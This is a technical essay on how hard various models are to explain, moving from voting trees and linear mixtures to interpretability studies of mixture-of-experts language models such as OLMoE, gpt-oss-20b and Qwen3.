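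The class NP contains the yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-hard problems, such as subset-sum, and the theorems below assume this. The settling question belongs to a related class, coNP, which contains the problems whose "no" answers can be checked in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for the hardest problems in coNP would also provide one for every problem in NP.

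### Several models that vote

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies models that vote on the outcome, like the trees in a random forest. In the table, "easy" means solvable in polynomial time, "hard" means at least as hard as the problems just described, and "harder" refers to a class that researchers believe is harder still.

| Question | One tree | Voting trees | One linear model | Voting linear models |
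|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this set of features settle the outcome? | easy | hard | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | easy | hard | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest set that settles it? | hard | harder | easy | harder |

The last row shows that a single tree isn't easy to explain for every question. The order reverses when the question is what share of all inputs would get a certain outcome, which is easy to answer for a tree and hard for a linear model. Barceló and colleagues therefore don't rank trees and linear models against each other.

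The settling question stays hard even if each voter uses at most three features, as long as there can be many voters. Reducing the number of voters helps when they are trees but not when they are linear models, because two linear models are enough to make both main questions hard.

The proof for two linear models is a short reduction from subset-sum. Each yes/no feature determines whether one number from the list is included. One model votes yes if the included numbers sum to less than the target, and the other if they sum to more. A tie counts as yes, so the outcome is "no" only when the sum equals the target. The input that includes no numbers gets a "yes", and the question is whether that outcome is guaranteed with no features fixed. It is guaranteed only if no subset sums to the target, so a fast way to answer this question would also solve subset-sum quickly. The difficulty comes entirely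 from combining the models, since each is trivial to analyse alone.

With trees, a computer can take each combination of one answer per tree, check whether any input could reach all of those answers at once, and count the votes. If k trees have m answers each, they have mᵏ combinations. Three trees with four answers each have 64, but 20 such trees have about a trillion. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. For human readers, Brüggenjürgen and colleagues also recommended few trees, at most five, but wanted every tree to be shallow.

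### From voting to routing

These theorems cover votes, weighted votes, averages and designs in which another model combines the outputs. They don't cover a router, which uses the input itself. The results for hard routing in this part and the next two are therefore original derivations adapted from the subset-sum proof, not published theorems.

Let yes/no features again decide which numbers to include, and let T be the target. The router picks expert 1 if the sum is at least T and expert 2 otherwise. Expert 1 answers 0 if the sum is at most T and 1 if it is larger. Expert 2 always answers 1. With a target of 16, the mixture behaves like this:

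| Sum of the included numbers | Expert | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 | 1 | 1 |

The mixture outputs 0 exactly when the subset selected by the input adds up to T. The input that selects no numbers gets a 1, and deciding whether any change to that input would produce a 0 means solving subset-sum. Both questions are therefore hard for two linear experts with a linear router, just as they are for two linear voters.

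The router alone can cause all of the difficulty. Suppose three experts have the fixed answers 1, 0 and 1, and let u be the sum of the included numbers. If the router gives them the scores 0, u − T + ½ and 2(u − T), the middle expert has the highest score only when u equals T. Each expert is a constant and easy to read, but deciding whether the mixture ever uses the middle one is as hard as subset-sum.

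This worst case depends on coefficients with many digits. If the coefficients are small whole numbers, like the points on a scorecard, a computer can go through the features one by one, keeping a list of the possible totals. When no total exceeds 1,000, the list has at most 1,001 entries. A mixture of two linear experts needs a list of pairs of totals, which is still manageable, but with many experts the router's scores make the list grow quickly.

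### Continuous features

Under hard routing, linear programming can answer the settling question in polynomial time if each feature can take any value within a fixed range. Linear programming finds the largest or smallest value of a linear formula under a set of linear inequalities. For each expert, the computer fixes the features in question, adds the inequalities that make the router choose that expert, and checks whether the expert's formula can reach the opposite outcome. A mixture of 20 experts takes 20 linear programs, each with 19 inequalities from the router.

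The subset-sum example shows why this helps. If each feature can take any value from 0 to 1, the problem becomes trivial. The four numbers add up to 28, so setting every feature to 4/7 gives exactly 16.

Bassan and colleagues write that their hardness proofs for linear models also hold for continuous features. This seems to be wrong for the settling question with two voters, because both vote "no" when two linear inequalities hold, and one linear program can check whether both can hold at once.

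The smallest-change question depends on what "smallest" means. If it means the smallest total amount of change, one linear program per expert is again enough. If it means the fewest features, the question stays hard. Suppose four features start at 0 and can rise to 1. The router picks expert 1 if

103x₁ + 105x₂ + 108x₃ + 112x₄ ≥ 316

and expert 1 answers 0 if

97x₁ + 95x₂ + 92x₃ + 88x₄ ≥ 284

Expert 2 always outputs 1. Adding the two conditions gives 200(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) ≥ 600, so if only three features may change, all three must rise to 1. The first condition then requires their numbers from the list 3, 5, 8 and 12 to add up to at least 16, and the second requires them to add up to at most 16. Finding these three features is a subset-sum problem with a limit on how many numbers can be used, which is also NP-hard.

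This matters less than it sounds for an applicant who wants to know what to change, because with 30 features there are only 4,525 ways to choose up to three of them, and a computer can try them all.

These results all assume hard routing. Under soft routing, the exponentials in the weights make the conditions nonlinear, so linear programs no longer give the answer.

### A million pieces or forty

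Much of the difference between voting and routing comes from how many pieces each cuts the input space into. A linear classifier cuts the space in two. If 20 of them vote and there are at least 20 features, their cuts can cross to form 2²⁰ (1,048,576) pieces, each with its own pattern of votes.

If a linear router picks one of the 20 classifiers instead, each classifier applies only inside its own region and cuts that region into at most two pieces, so the whole mixture has at most 40 pieces. Each region is also convex, as *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows for routers without intercepts. This means that if the same expert handles two applicants, it also handles anyone whose features lie on the straight line between theirs.

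This advantage shrinks when the router selects several experts at once. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) defines a separate region for every possible set of active experts. With two of 20 experts active, there are 190 possible sets.

The comparison is even simpler when the router is itself a tree, because the router and tree experts merge into one larger tree. The merged tree replaces each answer of the router's tree with the tree of the expert it selects. Two routing questions and three trees of depth two become a single tree with 11 questions and 12 answers, and both main questions are as easy to answer as for any other tree of that size. Merging three voting trees of the same depth could require up to 64 answers. If several branches of the router lead to the same expert, the merged tree has to repeat that expert's tree, so the mixture can be a shorter description of the same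 model. The Mixture of Decision Trees generally doesn't merge into an ordinary tree, because its router uses sloping borders.

### Fast for a computer and slow for a person

Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability. It measures how long a computer takes in the worst case, which can be quite different from how hard a model is for a reader to understand. A linear formula with 1,000 features is easy by this measure, though nobody could grasp it. The settling question is also easy for a mixture of 20 linear experts with continuous features, however long the formulas are.

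Additive models show the opposite mismatch. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove that both main questions are easy if the curves are smooth splines or if each feature has only a few possible values. If the curves come from neural networks and the features are continuous, both questions are hard, because finding a curve's exact highest and lowest points can take too long. A person looking at a plot would see at a glance roughly where those points are.

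The theorems and the reading experiments sometimes agree. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) reports a "stark contrast" between decision trees and rule lists. Rule lists look simpler but are much harder for a computer to explain. The students Bastani and colleagues tested also did better with the tree than with the rule list.

The measure also doesn't capture whether the groups mean anything to a reader, since renaming "women aged 50 or over" as "expert 7" doesn't change the computation.

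Fast exact answers can still help people indirectly. A lender's software could solve the 20 linear programs and tell an applicant which features settled the decision. The applicant would not have to read the router, though the whole model would be no easier to understand.

### Neural networks with a formula for every region

Many neural networks are also linear within regions. A ReLU network, a very common type, consists of units that each compute a weighted sum and output it if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. For any input, some units output their sum and the rest output zero. As long as that pattern stays the same, the network computes one linear formula. The pattern determines which formula applies, as a hard router does, but the predictions don't jump at the borders between regions.

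The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a network with one input and four units per layer that has 4ᴸ linear regions after L layers. With ten layers, it has 40 units and over a million regions. Typical networks have far fewer regions than the maximum, according to *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019). Along a straight line through the input space of an untrained network, the average number of regions grows only in proportion to the number of units.

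In a mixture with hard routing, the number of experts limits the number of regions, so a reader knows the maximum number of formulas. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU network with two or more hidden layers has more than one region is NP-hard. Both main questions are also hard for ReLU networks. Several networks that vote are no harder to explain than one, because a computer can quickly combine them into a single larger network. In terms of computational complexity, dividing a model into parts makes it harder to explain only if the parts are easy to explain on their own.

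Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, extracted the formulas from trained networks. One network, with four layers of 40 units, predicted repayment from the FICO data on home equity credit lines. It used 7,423 different formulas, each for one region of the inputs, for about 7,900 training cases, or almost one per applicant. Every applicant could get an exact linear explanation, but it would apply to almost no one else. In 98% of the regions, there was either a single applicant or a group of applicants who all had the same outcome.

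Most of these formulas were unnecessary. Sudjianto and colleagues merged neighbouring regions with similar formulas and fitted a new formula to each group. This left an average of 1.55 formulas over 100 random splits of the FICO data, with an AUC of 0.805 compared with the network's 0.800. They concluded that a single logistic regression was enough for these data.

Language models have exact local formulas too. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) reproduces the outputs of several models almost exactly with a linear calculation. Each calculation is for one input text, so it doesn't show what the model would do with a different one.

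On home loans, Sudjianto and colleagues started with a much smaller network. It had two layers of five units and divided the training data into 62 regions. Merging reduced these to three and raised the AUC on new cases from 0.832 to 0.839. In the largest group, which had a mixture of outcomes, the most important features were credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. In the group where most borrowers defaulted, the most important feature was whether the borrower was already behind on payments. The result is a mixture of three readable experts, but the original network still assigns each borrower to a group.

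## Large language models: describing the experts and describing the router

In the home-loan model, a person could read the three formulas but not the network that chose among them. In a large language model built as a mixture of experts, a person can read neither the experts nor the router. Each expert is a neural network, often with millions of weights, and the router works with numbers that don't stand for named quantities. Researchers therefore describe the experts and the routing in words and test how well these descriptions predict what the model does.

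### Several experts for every token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It represents each token as a list of numbers (2,048 in the open research model OLMoE) and updates this list layer by layer. In each layer, a step called attention first brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward network then processes each token's list separately, and the layer adds the result to the list. A dense model has one feed-forward network in each layer and uses it for every token, while a mixture of experts has many smaller ones in each layer, called experts.

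The layer combines hard and soft routing. For each token, the router computes a linear score for every expert and selects the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds the weighted sum of those experts' outputs to the token's list of numbers.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) lists the configurations of several such models. The last column below is the number of different sets of experts the router could select in a single layer.

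| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Possible sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 35,960 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 4.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 1.4 trillion |

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b sends each token through 4 of the 32 experts in a layer. There are 32 × 31 × 30 × 29 / 24 = 35,960 possible sets of four, where the division by 24 accounts for the different orders of the same four experts. The model repeats this selection in each of its 24 layers, so every token passes through 96 experts, and the number of possible routes has 110 digits.

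The router in one layer of OLMoE has 64 × 2,048 = 131,072 weights, far fewer than the roughly 6.3 million in each of the layer's 64 experts. In the linear mixture for store sales, the router had more parameters than all the experts together, but its inputs were facts such as the number of customers. The inputs to OLMoE's router are 2,048 numbers that mean little individually. After the first layer, these numbers also depend on the experts that processed the token and the tokens before it in earlier layers, so tracing a routing decision back to the text means working through all of those layers.

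### A rival that is also unreadable

Large neural networks write text far better than any model that a person can read directly, so researchers usually compare mixtures with dense networks that do a similar amount of computation per token. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the inside of an ordinary network "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

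A neuron, one of the intermediate numbers that a feed-forward network computes, is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation, known as superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

An expert processes only some of the tokens, so it might need fewer concepts and could have a separate neuron for each concept. That would make it easier to describe than a dense network. But explaining a mixture also requires explaining how it routes tokens to experts, which a dense network doesn't do.

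### Neurons inside experts

Herbst and colleagues tested whether neurons in experts are cleaner than neurons in dense models, using six mixtures, six dense models and 58 concepts. The concepts were simple properties of a token, such as being an adverb, belonging to the denominator of a fraction or defining a function in code. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it, and trained simple classifiers to recognise the concept from between 1 and 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, the concept is closely tied to that neuron.

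They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is 1 for a perfect classifier and low if either part is low.

Classifiers that used a single neuron from an expert often scored close to their maximum, while those that used a single neuron from a dense model did much worse. The gap narrowed as the classifiers used more neurons. OLMoE also did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses about seven times as many weights per token. Models with sparser routing had cleaner neurons. Qwen3, which selects one expert in 16, scored higher than Mixtral, which selects one in four.

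However, the router contributed to the result of this test. Herbst and colleagues evaluated each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, which they acknowledge acts as a first, coarse filter. Suppose a neuron responds to both digits and commas. In a dense model, the commas would count as errors. If the router never sends commas to the neuron's expert, the same neuron appears to detect only digits. That is a fair description of what the neuron does in the running model, but it depends on the routing.

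The neuron may also miss most examples of its concept. If the router sends an expert 500 of the 2,500 digits and the neuron flags all 500 and nothing else, its F1 score on the tokens that reach the expert is 1. Across all tokens, it finds only 20% of the digits, so its F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.2 / 1.2, or 0.33. The accurate label would be "digits among the tokens that reach this expert".

Filtering can also make the task easier. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are digits, a classifier that always answers "digit" has an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced data. Unless the tokens were rebalanced after filtering, some high scores may reflect how the router sorts tokens more than what the neurons respond to.

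The number of candidates matters too, because the researchers reported the best expert in the best layer for each concept. Qwen3 has 6,144 experts, OLMoE has 1,024 and Mixtral has 256, while OLMo-7B has only 32 feed-forward networks. The models with sparser routing therefore also had more chances to produce a high score. An average Qwen3 expert would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves fewer than 80 for testing. If the same tokens were used both to choose the best expert and to report its score, the models with the most experts would be more likely to score high by chance.

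The advantage may still be real despite these objections, since it appeared for nearly every concept and in all four categories. Testing a dense model on the same filtered tokens would show how much of the advantage comes from the router.

A mixture's output can be harder to interpret than a dense model's even if its neurons are cleaner. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained a dense model and a standard mixture, each with 19 layers, and examined the 768 numbers that each feed-forward layer adds to a token's list. A language model described what each number responds to and then tested the description on new passages. The researchers corrected the scores for descriptions that would fit other numbers equally well. The dense model scored 0.375 and the mixture 0.268, although the mixture selected only 38 of its 768 experts. That made it sparser than any model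 in the study by Herbst and colleagues. Every selected expert contributes to all 768 numbers, so each number is a sum of 38 contributions.

### Labels for whole experts

Researchers disagree about what the experts in language models specialise in. Some think they specialise in broad subjects such as biology or computer code, while others think they respond mainly to particular words and grammatical patterns. Herbst and colleagues argue that both views are incomplete and that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

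To label an expert, they looked for passages in which it had a large effect, measured by the size of its output multiplied by the router's weight. They used this measure because a selected expert may add almost nothing. They gave a language model 20 of these passages, along with the words that the expert made more likely, and asked for a one-sentence description. In a second request, they gave the language model the description with ten passages in which the expert was highly active and ten from other experts in the same layer, and asked it which passages fitted the description.

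Nearly 1,100 experts in three models received labels, most of which had F1 scores above 0.8. In Qwen3, scores often exceeded 0.9. One OLMoE expert detects the endings of chemical names, and another promotes patent vocabulary. A Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

To check that the labels describe real effects, the researchers had a language model write 20 new test sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts, based only on the labels, and then reviewed the sentences by hand. In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor to the expected word or among the top eight. The router selects only eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight mostly means that the router selected the expert. This is still informative, because it would happen by chance only 12.5% of the time. In the control test, which used sentences written for other experts, the router left the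 expert out 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the router leaves an average expert out for 87.5% of all tokens.

Some labels were clearly wrong. One expert was labeled "predicts achievement and overcoming verbs" because its examples included words such as "defeat" and "prevail", but it also responded before ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". The label correctly identified only one of the ten test passages, for an F1 score of 0.18.

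Herbst and colleagues also measured specialisation without labels. They sorted the model's vocabulary into groups and checked how far the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 small groups than with ten broad ones, which they take as evidence that experts have narrow tasks. But splitting groups can only preserve or increase this difference, so a specialist in a broad subject would probably show some increase too. The low scores for broad groups are better evidence against specialisation by subject.

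Specialisation can also be partial. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) examines a mixture in which tests of grammar favoured experts 1 and 3, and tests of syntax favoured experts 3 to 5. None of these experts handled only one category.

### What makes the router select an expert

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde describe what leads the router to select an expert. The router's formula is linear and exact, but its inputs have no names, so they first use a sparse autoencoder to translate the inputs into more recognisable features.

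A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to rebuild a token's list of numbers from a few entries in a large dictionary. For OLMoE, the dictionary has 32,768 entries, and each token can use only 32 of them. This limit encourages each entry to represent one recognisable pattern, such as words for bruises. The rebuilt list is only approximate, missing less than 1% of the variation in OLMoE's layer 3 but 22% in layer 15.

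The researchers then estimated how much removing each feature would reduce an expert's routing margin, its lead over the score it needs for selection. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and sorted their descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. The features of an expert with a single subject should all fall into one group, while 20 features chosen at random would fall into about 16.6 groups, or 50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰). In the deepest layer tested in each model, the experts' features fell into an average of 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE.

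Most experts therefore seem to handle a collection of fairly unrelated material. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for injuries, code and legal citations, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. Predicting exactly one group is too strict, though, because features for a subject like medicine could reasonably fall into several groups. The averages are also clearly below chance, so the collections aren't arbitrary.

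Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for this pattern. Subjects that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Training also penalises uneven use of the experts, which can force the router to spread a long passage on one subject across many of them.

To describe an expert, they collected passages for 45 of its features. For each feature, they included cases where the router selected the expert and cases where the feature was active but the router did not select the expert. A language model wrote a description from these contrasts. A second language model used the description to judge which of 100 passages contained tokens sent to the expert (15 did). The table shows average F1 scores.

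| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The 100 tokens that most often reach the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels made with the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| *RouterInterp* descriptions | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The new descriptions are clearly better than a list of tokens but far from complete. On gpt-oss-20b, one version had an average recall of 64% and an average precision of 47%. With 15 true cases in 100, that means finding about ten and raising about 11 false alarms. The language model that judged the passages seems a reasonable substitute for a human reader. It agreed with people on 86% of 150 examples, while two people agreed with each other on 81%.

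The descriptions are also long. The one for the expert that responds to injuries and diodes takes about 90 words. At that length, describing all 768 experts in gpt-oss-20b would take about 70,000 words, the length of a novel. Even a local explanation, covering only the 96 experts that a single token passes through, would take more than 8,000 words. Using 45 features instead of 25 added about 90 tokens to each description but raised the average score by only 0.03.

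### Narrow effects and broad routing

The two papers' F1 scores, above 0.8 in one and about 0.5 in the other, come from different tests. Suppose a description accepts 80% of an expert's passages and wrongly accepts 20% of the others. With ten passages of each kind, it accepts eight correctly and two wrongly, and its F1 score is 0.8. With 15 passages from the expert and 85 others, it accepts 12 correctly and 17 wrongly, and its score is 0.55. Lasy and colleagues also required a closer match between passage and description, and they say that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

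The two papers also describe different things. Herbst and colleagues searched two million tokens for the 40 passages in which each expert had the largest effect. An average OLMoE expert would process about 250,000 of those tokens, so its label is based on a tiny and unusual sample of what it processes. An expert could have one narrow role when its effect is strongest and many minor roles the rest of the time. This would explain why the labels did well on passages with large effects but predicted routing poorly.

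Inputs that look unrelated may also need the same operation. One OLMoE expert was labeled as completing common abbreviations because 11 of its 20 examples contained "i.e.". Its other examples included "An" followed by "swers", "j" followed by "ungle" and "N" followed by "issen". These examples have no subject in common, but in each one the expert helps finish a word or abbreviation that the previous token began. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts generally group inputs by the operation they need.

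The findings are therefore compatible, although the claim that an expert is a coherent unit goes further than the evidence. A two-part explanation needs a label for each expert and a description of the routing. In these models both are summaries that can be wrong, whereas the lender's formulas gave every score exactly.

### Routing by similarity

If a router is hard to describe after training, one alternative is to build it differently. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, give each expert a reference vector and route each token to the experts whose vectors point in the most similar direction. Training adjusts the vectors. The score for expert i is

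τ × (h · aᵢ) / (‖h‖ ‖aᵢ‖)

where h is the token's list of numbers, aᵢ is the expert's reference vector and τ is a scaling factor.

They compared this router with an ordinary linear one in small models with four layers and 256 experts per layer, using perplexity as the measure. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely next tokens, so lower is better. When training began with one expert per token and later used four, the similarity router had a perplexity of 12.57 and the linear router 12.45. When training began with two experts per token, the similarity router did better, with 12.52 against 12.57. This kind of routing loses almost no accuracy, at least in small models.

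The experts were no clearer, however. Three language models rated how well each expert's typical tokens belonged together, and the ratings barely differed between the two routers. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the training method determines how well experts specialise, whichever router a model uses. The three models put 44 to 54% of the experts in grammatical categories, such as punctuation, suffixes and function words, and 18 to 37% in categories of meaning.

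The claimed advantage is that a reader can inspect the similarity behind each decision. In one example, the token "film" goes mainly to an expert whose typical tokens include "film" and "movie", and "December" goes to one for the names of months. But "positive" goes to an expert whose typical tokens are "is", "Bell" and "Mah". Although the similarity score explains that decision exactly, the reader learns nothing useful from it.

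The formula also differs little from a linear router's. The length ‖h‖ is the same for every expert, so the experts rank in the same order as they would under a linear router whose weight vectors all have length one. With either router, a reader has to look at the tokens close to a vector of unnamed numbers to find out what it represents.

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, a follow-up by the same researchers, makes the experts as simple as possible. Each expert computes a weighted sum of the numbers that represent a token and applies a fixed function to it. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the result and adds that list to the token's numbers. The researchers looked up the words that each of 8,192 experts promotes. About 15% of the experts had a clear subject, such as European capitals or words like "before" and "after". Another 8% turned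 one kind of input into another kind of output, and 12% promoted very common tokens and fragments. The remaining 65% mixed several subjects to some degree, so even very simple experts often lack a simple description.

The clear labels did predict the effects of changing the routing. Pushing it towards an expert for time words raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts, though models with linear routers gave similar control. Routing also depends on context. In the first routing step, the word "bank" shared only 14% of its experts between a sentence about a river and one about finance, which helps explain why a list of tokens is a poor guide to routing.

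### Designing the experts for readability

MoE-X takes the opposite approach and tries to make the neurons inside the experts easier to interpret. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, point out that a mixture is mathematically the same as one very wide feed-forward network in which most neurons are switched off. A reader could therefore ignore the division into experts and study the neurons directly, counting the router's weights as part of their activity. The researchers had found in preliminary tests that wide networks with few active neurons were easier to interpret.

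They made two changes to a standard mixture. The experts use ReLU neurons, which output zero unless the weighted sum of their inputs is positive. The router favours experts that would have the fewest active neurons for the token, using a quick estimate that avoids running every expert.

The models were trained on records of chess games, so what their neurons represent can be checked against the position on the board. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the position, averaged over the properties. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the position.

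| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Standard mixture | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Mixture with the new router only | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| Mixture with ReLU experts only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X, with both | 0.428 | 0.840 |

All three complete designs predicted the games about equally well. The improvement over a standard mixture came almost entirely from the ReLU experts, which reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. ReLU neurons alone did not help a dense model, whose coverage fell to 0.312.

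Coverage also favours models with more neurons, because it uses the best neuron for each property. The mixtures had 16,384 neurons per layer and the dense model had 4,096. Size does not fully explain the difference, though, because two other mixture designs with many small experts had lower coverage than the dense model.

On ordinary text, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42, compared with 18.36 for a standard mixture and 22.83 for a dense model. The larger MoE-X had a perplexity of 14.78, compared with 15.43 and 17.19. The dense models used fewer weights per token, which partly explains their worse scores. Descriptions of neurons in the smaller MoE-X were about as accurate as descriptions of sparse autoencoder features from a dense model, and those for the larger version were more accurate.

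MoE-X did not make the routing easier to explain. It selects an expert because few of that expert's neurons would be active, so the exact reason for a routing decision does not directly describe the meaning of the text. To learn what kind of token reaches the expert, a reader still has to collect examples and look for a pattern.

Mankash and colleagues address the overlap between experts in their *Mixture of Wide Experts*. Each of their 768 experts reads a token's whole list of numbers but contributes to only one number in the layer's output, so no two experts in the same layer can change the same number. This raised the readability score from 0.268 for a standard mixture to 0.523. The dense model scored 0.375, or 0.489 after a sparse autoencoder had translated its output into features.

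The separation was useful in a small experiment. After "A right angle is 90", the model predicts "degrees". When the researchers copied seven output values from that prompt into the model's run on "A rectangle has four", the prediction changed from "sides" to "degrees".

The new design also kept only about 15% of the standard mixture's lead in accuracy over the dense model, measured by prediction error. The errors correspond to perplexities of about 11.6 for the dense model, 11.2 for the new design and 9.2 for the standard mixture, which used slightly more computation. Attention and later layers can still combine the separated numbers, so the guarantee applies to one layer at a time.

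### One network with few connections

The nearest equivalent to a single interpretable model is a language model with most of its connections removed. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI train such models by forcing most weights to be zero. These models have no router to explain, and each neuron has so few connections that a reader can follow how information moves through the network.

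For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance on the task, and they called the remaining part a circuit. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar prediction error. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, which is good evidence that the model uses it. Gao and colleagues report that people can often draw a complete circuit on a whiteboard.

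These circuits explain more than an expert's label does, because they show which neurons connect to which and how the calculation proceeds. But each circuit covers one simple behaviour, so understanding several of them would still not provide a global explanation of the model.

A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights have explanations of their own, a much larger share than in dense models. This matters because a weight can play a different role in each circuit, so explaining it for one task may not explain it in general.

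Gao and colleagues found that, for a given model size, removing more connections made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. By comparison, just seven experts in a single layer of OLMoE have about 44 million weights. The researchers also describe the sparse models as extremely expensive to train and run, and they doubt that anyone will use the method to train the most capable models directly.

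Companies already use mixtures at large scale because routing saves computation, so any gain in readability comes with no further trade-off. Sparse weights are meant to make a model readable, but they require more computation and reduce its capability. Gao and colleagues are also trying to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. Their results so far are preliminary.
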